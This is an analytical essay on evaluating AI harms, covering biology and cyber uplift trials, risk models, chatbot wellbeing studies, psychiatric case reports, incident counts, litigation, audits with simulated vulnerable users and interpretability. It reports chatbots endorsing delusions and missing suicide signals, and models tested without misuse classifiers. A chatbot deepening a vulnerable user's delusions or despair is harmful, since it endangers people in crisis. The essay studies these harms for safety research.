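| Biological attack | Skill at laboratory work | Someone who wants to hurt people gets the materials, finishes the work and uses the result |
| Break-in at a firm | Skill and speed at finding weaknesses | An attacker picks a target and gets past its defences |
| Psychiatric crisis | Mood, or confidence in a false belief | The change lasts and deepens, and nobody steps in |

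An uplift study is a trial that measures how access to a model changes people's ability to do a task. Some participants get the model and others get a comparator such as web search. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups, and it can be negative.

A model may have a smaller effect on the harm than on an early step towards it. Suppose 100 novices try to plan a laboratory procedure and then carry it out. Without a model, 10 of them produce a sound plan and 5 of those succeed in the laboratory. With a model, 40 produce a sound plan. If half of these also succeeded, the model would have quadrupled both sound plans and successes. But the 30 extra planners couldn't plan without help, and they may be worse at laboratory work too. If only one of them succeeds, successes rise from 5 to 6. A trial that measured only the plans would show a fourfold uplift, even though successes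 rose by only 20%.

A trial can also miss an effect. If the model helps people fix mistakes in the laboratory but not write plans, a trial of planning won't detect that help. And a trial that assigns everyone the same task can't show whether the model leads more people to attempt it.

### Misleading surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers use the term "surrogate endpoint" for an intermediate outcome that stands in for the final one, and they have learned to distrust such outcomes. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress those beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, first reported in 1989, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more of the patients who took them died suddenly. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes this case and several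 like it. Fluoride increased bone density in people with osteoporosis, but they had more fractures. Hormone replacement therapy improved women's blood fats but increased their rate of heart attacks.

A treatment can do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the heart drugs did. A chatbot might make a lonely man feel better while replacing the friends who would have noticed that he was becoming ill. A trial that measured only mood would show a benefit. In other cases, the surrogate and the final outcome only share a cause, so changing the surrogate does not change the outcome.

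Correlation is therefore only the first test a surrogate has to pass. The criteria in *Early Fungicidal Activity as a Candidate Surrogate Endpoint for All-Cause Mortality* also require trials to show that the treatment changes both the surrogate and the final outcome, that the surrogate affects the final outcome, and that the treatment's effect on the final outcome runs through the surrogate. The speed at which patients with a form of meningitis cleared the fungus correlated with mortality, but the trials did not consistently support the other criteria. Nobody can run these further tests for biological attacks, because no trial will ever have attacks as its outcome. Anyone writing a safety case has to support each later link with other evidence or list it as an assumption.

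Doctors still use surrogates widely because trials of them are smaller and shorter. Surrogates are the primary outcome in 17% to 78% of trials, depending on the field and the definition, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. But a trial large enough to detect an effect on a surrogate may be too small to detect one on the final outcome, which can make a valid surrogate seem invalid. In simulated cancer-screening trials in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, the chance of detecting an effect was 76% for advanced cancer but 37% for deaths. The same can happen in an uplift study when many people complete the early steps and few complete the last one.

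### A trial with 153 laboratory novices

Very few participants completed the last step in the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, using safe materials, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. Of these participants, 76 had the internet with all language models blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

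The team's primary outcome, chosen in advance, was finishing the three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the true rate with only the internet is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with models of anywhere from 1.6% to 17%.

The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate they saw in the internet group, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. The result is therefore weak evidence that models give novices no help. A later section on claims of no harm discusses this problem.

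After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence. The estimate assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about another. Participants succeeded much more often at growing cells than at the harder tasks, so the pooled figure is less reliable for the hard tasks, which are the ones that would stop a novice.

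There were also signs that models helped with intermediate steps. With models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step in the group with models than in the group without. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate results would be, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. The pattern is what one would expect if models helped somewhat and the trial was too small to show it in the final outcome, but also if they helped only with the easy parts.

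The trial supports the fairly narrow claim that mid-2025 models probably did not make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. A board deciding about a model can't rely on this claim if it considers a doubling unacceptable. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because both models and people's skill at using them are improving.

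Tests on a computer have found much larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, describes one with 57 novices in which models made participants 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks. That study and the one in Boston both used o3 and models from the Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 series, but the people and tasks differed, so the laboratory may not account for the whole gap. The Boston study does suggest some reasons why models might help less in a laboratory. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. Models also often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. A developer who relied on the computer test alone would probably overestimate how much its model helps a novice in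 a laboratory.

### Should uplift studies aim for statistical significance?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, were asked to make harmless bacteria produce a protein over three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, its group would still get at least three of the four successes by chance about 26% of the time.

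They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They prefer to divide a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, and to record closely what happens in each. In preparatory sessions, this approach revealed a problem that a success rate would have hidden. A version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

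Such observations can show a developer where a safeguard would help most, and they can support the pathway branch of the argument tree. Statistics are still needed because people differ, which is why researchers randomise participants and recruit more of them. The required sample can be feasible. If o1 raised success from 20% to 60%, roughly 25 people in each group would have been enough to detect the effect most of the time. A safety case that claims an uplift is below some margin also needs an upper limit on the uplift, which descriptive observations can't provide. One study can include both approaches, as Hong and colleagues did by measuring progress step by step and running a hypothesis test.

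Another weakness of the pilot is that experts gave hints to stuck participants in both groups. Participants who got this help needed a chatbot less, so the pilot may have underestimated the uplift.

### Trials of chatbots and wellbeing

Mood is easier to study at scale than laboratory skill. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

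Critics of chatbots are most likely to quote the finding, from a randomised trial, that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent. The investigators randomly assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to talk to it, so this finding is only a correlation. Lonely people may have talked more, and the finding needs the same checks as a correlation from hospital records. Since every participant used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether using one is worse than using none.

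One remedy is to randomise the dose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports experiments that randomised how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or more impersonal by set amounts. They first checked with 297 people that the adjustment worked without making the model incoherent. Then 1,506 British adults had a single exposure, with a follow-up a month later, and 2,028 signed up for repeated sessions. The effects depended on both the dose and the amount of exposure. In the repeated sessions, 78.6% of people completed every measurement. Dropout was similar in every group, so it probably didn't hide harm from the warmest version.

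This design suits a claim about a safeguard, such as "making M less affectionate reduces loneliness", much better than it suits the claim about psychiatric admissions. If 1 in 10,000 people has a crisis each year, a month-long trial of 2,000 people has about a 1 in 60 chance of including even one crisis. The investigators therefore have to measure average mood, which can change very differently from the number of people in crisis.

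Suppose distress follows a bell curve and people have a crisis when they are more than three standard deviations above the current average, as 13.5 people in every 10,000 are. If a chatbot raises everyone's distress by a tenth of a standard deviation, which most people would hardly notice, the number in crisis rises to 18.7. A trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect a shift that small. Now suppose the chatbot instead calms some users and upsets others, so that the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 10%. The number in crisis rises to about 32 in 10,000, more than double the original number, but a comparison of averages would show no difference. Investigators should therefore report how many people got much worse as well as the average.

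### Threats to the validity of these trials

A randomised trial can still measure the wrong thing. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. They grouped the difficulties these people described by whether they cast doubt on what the measurements mean, on the causal comparison, or on whether the result applies in other settings. Hong and colleagues' trial faced most of these difficulties.

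| Threat | Effect on the result | In the trial by Hong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The comparison group uses a model in secret | Uplift looks smaller than it is | Laptops and network blocked models; 4 of 76 people admitted occasional use |
| The model changes during the trial | The result is an average over versions | Participants received two newer models in the last weeks |
| Participants are unused to AI | Skilled users might gain more | Everyone had four hours of training |
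| Participants know their group | Confidence and effort may change | Assessors didn't know who was in which group, but participants did |
| Participants differ from real attackers | Uplift may be larger or smaller | Most were students, paid by the hour |
| The trial covers only one route to the harm | Uplift on other routes stays hidden | Participants did five set tasks |

Some of these problems are worse for AI than for medicine. A patient who doesn't get the trial drug usually can't buy it elsewhere, as one interviewee pointed out, but anyone can open a chatbot. Researchers have responded with restricted laptops and "amnesty" periods, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Another interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to answer, although its name had not changed. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version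 for the length of a study.

The choice of participants is harder to fix. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that researchers can't recruit terrorists and so have to guess which traits of terrorists matter. An AI company that tests its own staff may get participants who are more technically skilled than many attackers. People's skill at using AI will also change within a year. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected that a novice who had never used AI would gain little from it, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. A developer who releases a model for two years should therefore ask how much it will help people who have learned to use it, which a trial of beginners can't measure.

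*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, though nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Its most practical idea for a safety case is a standard sentence for reporting every result. For the laboratory trial, the sentence would be: among novices doing these core tasks, assignment to mid-2025 models multiplied the rate of completion by an estimated 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks, and anything beyond that requires more evidence. A developer could not use this format to claim that "our model gives no meaningful help to bioterrorists", because it limits the claim to the people, tasks, models and period studied.

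The guidelines recommend that researchers accept a new claim about AI's effects only if P is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, because early false positives could mislead the field. The stricter threshold is reasonable for a claim that AI makes programmers faster, but it could do damage in a safety case. When a trial tests dangerous skills, missing a real uplift is usually worse than a false positive, and the stricter threshold makes a miss more likely unless the trial has about 70% more participants. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, and a board that looks at the upper end of the interval will be less easily misled than one that looks only at P.

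### From uplift to expected harm

Even a perfect uplift trial doesn't tell a board how many attacks to expect. Risk models try to bridge this gap. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, each for a different type of cyberattack. Their basic structure is a product:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

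The table below applies it to one type of attack, with invented numbers.

| Factor | No AI | With M | Possible source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | Expert judgement |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 15 | Incident reports, expert judgement |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | Uplift trial |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | Insurance claims |
| Expected yearly damage | $1 million | $2.7 million | The product of the rows above |

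A trial could measure only the rise in the chance of success, which by itself would raise the damage to $1.5 million. The remaining $1.2 million depends on how many people attack and how often, which no trial has measured.

Murray and colleagues also estimated the chance of success without uplift trials. They started from two benchmarks, sets of hacking problems that a model tries to solve on its own, and asked experts to estimate each factor from a given score. Benchmarks measure the model even earlier in the chain, before any human has used it. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. For the other eight, the team had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

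The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The simulated experts matched the humans closely on probabilities but often predicted less uplift in the quantities, and they were also less uncertain. A developer who used simulated experts in its safety case would tend to get lower and more confident risk estimates for the factors with the least evidence than human experts would give.

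The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Multiplying the factors compounds their uncertainty. If each of the four factors could plausibly be half or double its central estimate, and the errors are independent, the expected damage could be from a quarter of the central figure to four times as much. If the errors are correlated, because an expert who overrates AI overrates it on every factor, the range extends from a sixteenth to sixteen times.

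In seven of the nine scenarios, the risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than with little or no AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the main benefit is showing experts where they disagree. A safety case can use a risk model in the same way, with each factor as a sub-claim that a reviewer can challenge separately. If the result depends mostly on the number of attackers, better evidence about attackers would help the board more than another benchmark.

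The laboratory trial offers a rare check on expert judgement of this kind. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed before the results were known, predicted that 12% of people with only the internet and 27% of people with models would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The predicted ratio of 2.25 is within the trial's confidence interval, so they may have been right about the relative effect. But they overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model by a factor of five, and a risk model that used their forecast would have overstated the expected harm from novices by the same factor.

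## Case reports, transcripts and evidence of mechanism

Psychiatric crises are too rare for most trials to study, so much of the evidence on crises among chatbot users comes from single cases, such as a psychiatrist's report, a family's lawsuit or a conversation log. A good case report can show a possible pathway from use to harm, the order of events and the other causes present, but not how often chatbot users come to harm.

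### What a single case can show

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved little. He had previously spent a few hours on games and social media, but now he spent most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. Heavy chatbot use came after the diagnosis, so it can't have started the psychosis. It may have kept the delusions going, but he may also have been skipping his medication or taking a drug that didn't work for him.

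Other reports identify an alternative cause. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects the general view behind this conclusion, that case studies can only suggest causes for other methods to test. She points out that investigators traced the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a failed seal without a comparison group. She lists five kinds of evidence and illustrates them with an imaginary case in which she swallows poison, takes an emetic (a drug that causes vomiting) and survives. The last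 column of the table applies her list to an invented user of M.

| Kind of evidence | Did the emetic save her? | Did M cause his delusion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No other cause explains the outcome | Few people survive this poison, and she took no antidote | He took no drugs, slept normally and had no earlier symptoms |
| The conditions that the cause needs were present | She took the emetic before her body absorbed much poison | He trusted M and discussed the belief with nobody else |
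| The expected steps occurred | She vomited | Over several weeks of messages, a vague suspicion became a fixed belief |
| The cause left traces of its action | The vomit contained much of the poison | The delusion includes names that M made up |
| The effect has the right timing and size | Her symptoms matched the poison left in her body | The belief hardened after M endorsed it |

The names M made up would be strong evidence that it shaped the delusion. They would be weaker evidence that he would have stayed well without M, because he might have developed a different delusion. Ruling out other causes is also harder than in the poisoning case. Psychosis often begins in young adults for no reason doctors can identify, so excluding every known cause would still leave the unknown ones.

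Cartwright accepts that the strength of a case depends on how sure we are of each fact and of its link to the conclusion, and that there is no formula for combining these judgments. The review is therefore probably right about the case reports published so far, which seldom include all five kinds of evidence. A case with complete chat logs and medical records could establish more.

Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing symptoms sometimes stop it to see whether the symptoms disappear, and occasionally restart it to see whether they return. This test is hard to apply to chatbots. A patient who loses access to M may enter hospital and start medication in the same week, so it would be unclear which change led to any improvement, and no doctor would restart the conversations to see whether the delusions came back.

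Studies of groups have the opposite weakness. Cartwright writes the outcome for person i as:

O(i) = α(i)T(i) + W(i)

T is the exposure, W is the contribution of causes that act independently of it, and α is how much the exposure adds for a given person in their circumstances. A trial estimates only the average of α, whereas a case study is meant to show whether α was zero for one person.

### Why cases give no rate

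In February 2026 a Danish group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published a search of 10.7 million clinical notes from the psychiatric records of 53,974 patients in the Central Denmark Region. The notes dated from September 2022 to June 2025. The group searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently, settled their disagreements, and judged the notes on 38 patients compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Notes on 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as easing loneliness or learning about an illness.

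The 38 recorded cases of harm don't give a rate of harm among chatbot users, though a critic could use them to claim 30% and a developer 0.07%. The 30% comes from dividing by the 126 patients whose chatbot use staff recorded, and staff are more likely to record use that worries them. The 0.07% comes from dividing by all 53,974 patients, who include people who never used a chatbot, and staff didn't routinely ask about use. If a third of the patients used chatbots and staff recorded one in 20 harms, about 4% of users would have been harmed. The true rate can't be calculated yet, because estimates of chatbot use among psychiatric patients are largely absent, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*.

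Some of the 38 patients might also have become as ill without a chatbot. The researchers counted cases in which a patient had delusions about a chatbot, but people with psychosis had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed. The group wrote that its findings are by no means evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbots.

Public accounts of the study were less cautious. Aarhus University's *New research* describes cases in which chatbot use "appears to have had negative consequences". Newsmax reported that dozens of patients had suffered harm "as a result of" using a chatbot. Østergaard said that a causal link is difficult to prove, but that there is now enough evidence to conclude that leaving safety to the companies is too risky. These two statements are compatible, since a regulator can reasonably act on a suspicion.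 But a safety case can't use the second as evidence that M causes psychiatric admissions.

News reports are a worse source for estimating rates. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) analysed 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete coding, 45 attributed the harm mainly to the AI system's behaviour. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 articles, and police or medical documents in only one. Only 4 of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation, and at least 38 gave no information about the person's psychiatric history.

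The journalists usually chose their verbs carefully. Of the 61 articles, 33 used "alleged", 14 used "contributed to" and only 5 used "caused". Leaving out whether someone was already ill is a bigger problem, because readers then can't judge whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot.

Hudon's counts are also easy to misuse. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles, but several articles can describe the same death. The outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 articles about minors and 17 of 35 about adults. Editors may be more likely to cover a child's death than a child's hospital stay, so this difference doesn't show that chatbots are more dangerous for children. Lawsuits probably also influence which cases are covered, since they appeared in 42 of the 45 articles for which Hudon had information on legal action.

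Databases of AI incidents have similar problems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If use of a product triples and the share of incidents that are recorded doubles, the count rises sixfold even though the product is no more dangerous. In one worked example, a database was searched for conversations in which an American user sought support and a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The count was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only six of the 2025 entries were individual cases. The increase comes almost entirely from entries that cover many people at once, such as one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

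Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating growth in harm separately from growth in use, and not classifying a trend when the data are too poor. Comparing two periods removes reporting bias only if the bias is the same in both, which is unlikely for a harm that has just started getting heavy press coverage. Even an accurate rate of harmful replies would be an intermediate outcome, because it doesn't measure how many users were hurt.

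Case reports and incident data are more useful for designing a study of rates than for replacing one. The Danish notes give investigators reason to count manic episodes and eating disorders as well as delusions, and the two case reports give them reason to record drug use and the date of the first symptoms.

### General and specific causation in court

When someone sues over a drug or chemical, American courts usually distinguish general causation (whether the exposure can cause this kind of harm at all) from specific causation (whether it caused the harm in this case). The claim about version 3 of M goes further than general causation because it also includes how much the risk rises. A bereaved family who sued would have to persuade the court of specific causation, meaning that the model caused their relative's death.

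In a civil case, the family must show that its account is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. Lawyers sometimes derive this probability from a risk ratio. If the risk is R1 with the exposure and R0 without it, the share of exposed cases in excess of those expected without the exposure is:

attributable fraction = (R1 − R0) / R1 = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 30 in 100,000 users have a crisis, and only 10 would have had one without M. The ratio is 3, and 20 of the 30 crises, or 67%, are excess. A ratio of 2 gives exactly 50%, so if the ratio is above 2, a randomly chosen crisis among users would more likely than not have been absent without M. An American appeals court used this reasoning in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about birth defects and a drug for morning sickness, when it required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

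The inference fails if the ratio is confounded. In the insomnia example in the first section, users had 64 crises and non-users had 28, so the formula gives 56%, although the chatbot caused none of the crises.

The attributable fraction can also be wrong for individuals because it is an average over people whom M affects differently. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users have bipolar disorder, and M raises the number of crises among them from 20 to 60 a year. The other 9,000 users have 18 crises a year with or without M. The overall ratio is 78 / 38, or 2.05, and the attributable fraction is 51%. The correct fraction is 67% for users with bipolar disorder and zero for everyone else. A court that relied on the overall ratio would award damages to people whom M hadn't harmed.

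A ratio below 2 doesn't prove the opposite, because M may prevent some crises while causing others. Suppose 10 users would have a crisis without M, and M prevents 5 of these crises but causes 10 new ones. 15 crises then occur, so the ratio is 1.5 and the formula gives 33%, but M caused 10 of the 15, or 67%. M might also make crises happen earlier. If those crises would have happened within a ten-year study anyway, the ratio could be 1 even though these users lost years of good health because of M.

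A jury can decide causation without a ratio. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury considered whether Meta and YouTube were a "substantial factor" in causing a 20-year-old woman's mental health problems (Fox Business, *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). In California, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. The woman testified that addiction to social media had made her existing struggles worse, and a majority of jurors agreed (Newsday, 2026). The jury found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor (Fortune, 2026).

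Meta was to pay 70% of the $6 million in damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). That percentage divides the damages between the two companies and doesn't measure how much of the woman's depression came from social media. The verdict also concerns one woman and two social media platforms, so it is not evidence of how often chatbots harm their users.

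Families have also sued OpenAI and Character.AI, alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of these suits in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused those deaths. In another suit, over Gemini, Google's defence is that the chatbot identified itself as an AI and referred the man to crisis hotlines several times (Improve the News Foundation, 2026). This is relevant to whether Google was careless, but it doesn't settle causation, because a chatbot can provide a hotline number and still deepen someone's despair. The chat logs and internal studies that companies disclose during lawsuits may be more useful for a safety case than the verdicts.

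### Transcripts from real and simulated users

Transcripts record what a chatbot did and in what order. A random sample of them also has a denominator, which case reports lack. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers list Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, as their affiliation. A language model flagged conversations that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the flagged ones that Ash's separate safety filter had missed, confirming 80 cases. Ash itself had provided crisis information in 77 of them, and the other three involved self-harm.

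Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash provided crisis information in all six. The team concludes that failures occur in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only those six conversations tested whether Ash would respond correctly. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% among users who needed help, so a safety case should report both figures.

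Real transcripts can also reveal failures that testers wouldn't think to look for. One Ash user had described a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the safety filter missed later messages that used only the code.

Researchers can use simulated users to test a model before release and without risk to anyone. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. The chatbot missed signs of suicide risk in only 1.5% of their ratings, but in 53.3% it failed to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. A developer could use this result to improve the chatbot, but the result doesn't show how many lives the improvement would save.

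SIM-VAIL, described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), is a larger audit of the same kind. It created 30 simulated users by pairing each of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and mania, with each of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. A language model played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total, lasting up to ten turns. Another model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania, rose as conversations went on, and were lower for simulated users with no vulnerability. Newer versions generally scored better than older ones, except for Grok.

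The most useful evidence for a causal argument comes from two experiments on 482 of these conversations. In the first, Weilnhammer and colleagues took the user's message just before the first reply that scored 7 or more. They generated a new reply to that message and another to a calmer version of it, and the calmer version led to a less concerning reply. In the second, they replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one and let both versions of the conversation continue. The safer version remained less concerning for the next five turns, by an estimated 0.41 points on the ten-point scale.

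Rerunning a conversation with one message changed comes close to observing both potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), although chatbots' replies vary somewhat at random. The outcome is the text of a chatbot's replies to another language model, so these reruns don't directly measure whether a person has a psychiatric crisis.

The scores also don't show how often real users receive such replies, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", but such tests could just as well overstate the everyday rate. The researchers tested the models through developers' interfaces, without the memory and extra safeguards of the consumer products. A ten-turn conversation also can't reproduce the drift towards delusions over days or weeks that *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes.

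The scoring is another weak point. Individual clinicians' ratings of single replies correlated at only 0.49 with the model's, although they correlated even less with one another's (0.41). Two language models' scores for whole conversations correlated at 0.91. Whole conversations are easier to score consistently than single replies, which explains some of the difference, but the models may also share biases that clinicians don't have.

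An audit can still help with the carry-over branch of the argument tree. Running versions 2 and 3 of M through the same 30 profiles would show whether they behave alike towards vulnerable users. If they do, a study of version 2 is more likely to apply to version 3.

### Interventions inside the model

Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a model's behaviour in its internal activity. Suppose M's developer finds a pattern of activity that appears when M is about to endorse a delusion, and adds a safeguard that suppresses that pattern. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to determine which claims such a discovery supports. The paper's example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, and the table applies the same reasoning to M.

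| Level | Question about M | What a positive answer leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Does the pattern predict when M endorses a delusion? | Whether the pattern has any influence on the reply |
| Intervention | Does suppressing it reduce endorsements over a set of prompts? | Whether M has other routes to the same reply, and whether the effect holds for new prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would suppressing it have prevented the endorsement in this one conversation? | Whether the same is true of any other conversation |

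Evidence from one level isn't enough to answer a question at the next, and Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often describe associations in causal language. For example, something earlier in M's processing might produce both the pattern and the endorsement, just as distress can lead to both chatbot use and a crisis. In that case, suppressing the pattern wouldn't change the endorsement.

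Interventions solve that problem, but researchers may still misidentify what they have changed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which no analysis can separate if they always vary together in the data. M's warmth and its agreement with users might be linked in the same way. A safeguard meant to stop M from endorsing delusions could then also make it colder towards lonely people, and its developer wouldn't know which change had produced an effect on users. Joshi and colleagues also cite cases in which removing part of a model suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the finding proved fragile on different ones. A developer who claims that a safeguard works should therefore test it on kinds of conversation other than those used to find the pattern.

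Experiments of this kind can show why M produces a harmful reply, which a correlation in hospital records can't. But they measure text, so they don't show how the reply affects a person. For common outcomes such as loneliness, researchers can measure some of these effects by giving the altered model to people, as in the trial of chatbot warmth described in the last section.

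## Weighing evidence of different kinds together

A board deciding about M might have a hospital study in which heavy users had more admissions, a month-long trial that found no change in mood, a few case reports and an audit in which M endorsed delusions. Epidemiologists had similarly mixed evidence in the 1950s when they judged whether smoking caused lung cancer. Nobody could run a trial or explain how smoke produced a tumour. Much of what they learned applies to AI models, but some of it depends on features of cigarettes that chatbots don't share.

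### Smoking, lung cancer and Hill's nine viewpoints

In 1948 and 1949 the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients of the same age and sex who did not have the disease. *Proof of Causality* (Doll, 2002) reports that only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. Men who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had about 27 times the risk of men who had never smoked.

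Lung cancer patients might have exaggerated their smoking, or interviewers might have pressed them harder. Doll and Hill checked for this by looking at patients whom doctors had wrongly suspected of having lung cancer. These patients reported about as much smoking as other patients without the disease, so the suspicion had not distorted the answers.

The statistician Ronald Fisher raised a more serious objection, that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. As evidence, he showed that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than other twins. Doll and Hill could not rule this out at first. Evidence that ruled it out came years later, from changes in whole populations after some groups gave up smoking, and from identical twins with different smoking habits. Fisher had argued from the 1950 study alone, whereas Doll attributes the eventual conclusion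 that smoking causes lung cancer to large amounts of data from varied sources.

*The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) lists nine viewpoints from which to examine an association before calling it causal. The last column below applies them to the claim that chatbots cause psychiatric harm.

| Viewpoint | Hill's evidence or example | Use for chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength | Smokers died of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers | Good, but known associations are weak |
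| Consistency | 36 studies of different kinds linked smoking to lung cancer | Limited, because models change |
| Specificity | Smoking raised lung cancer deaths far more than other deaths | Poor |
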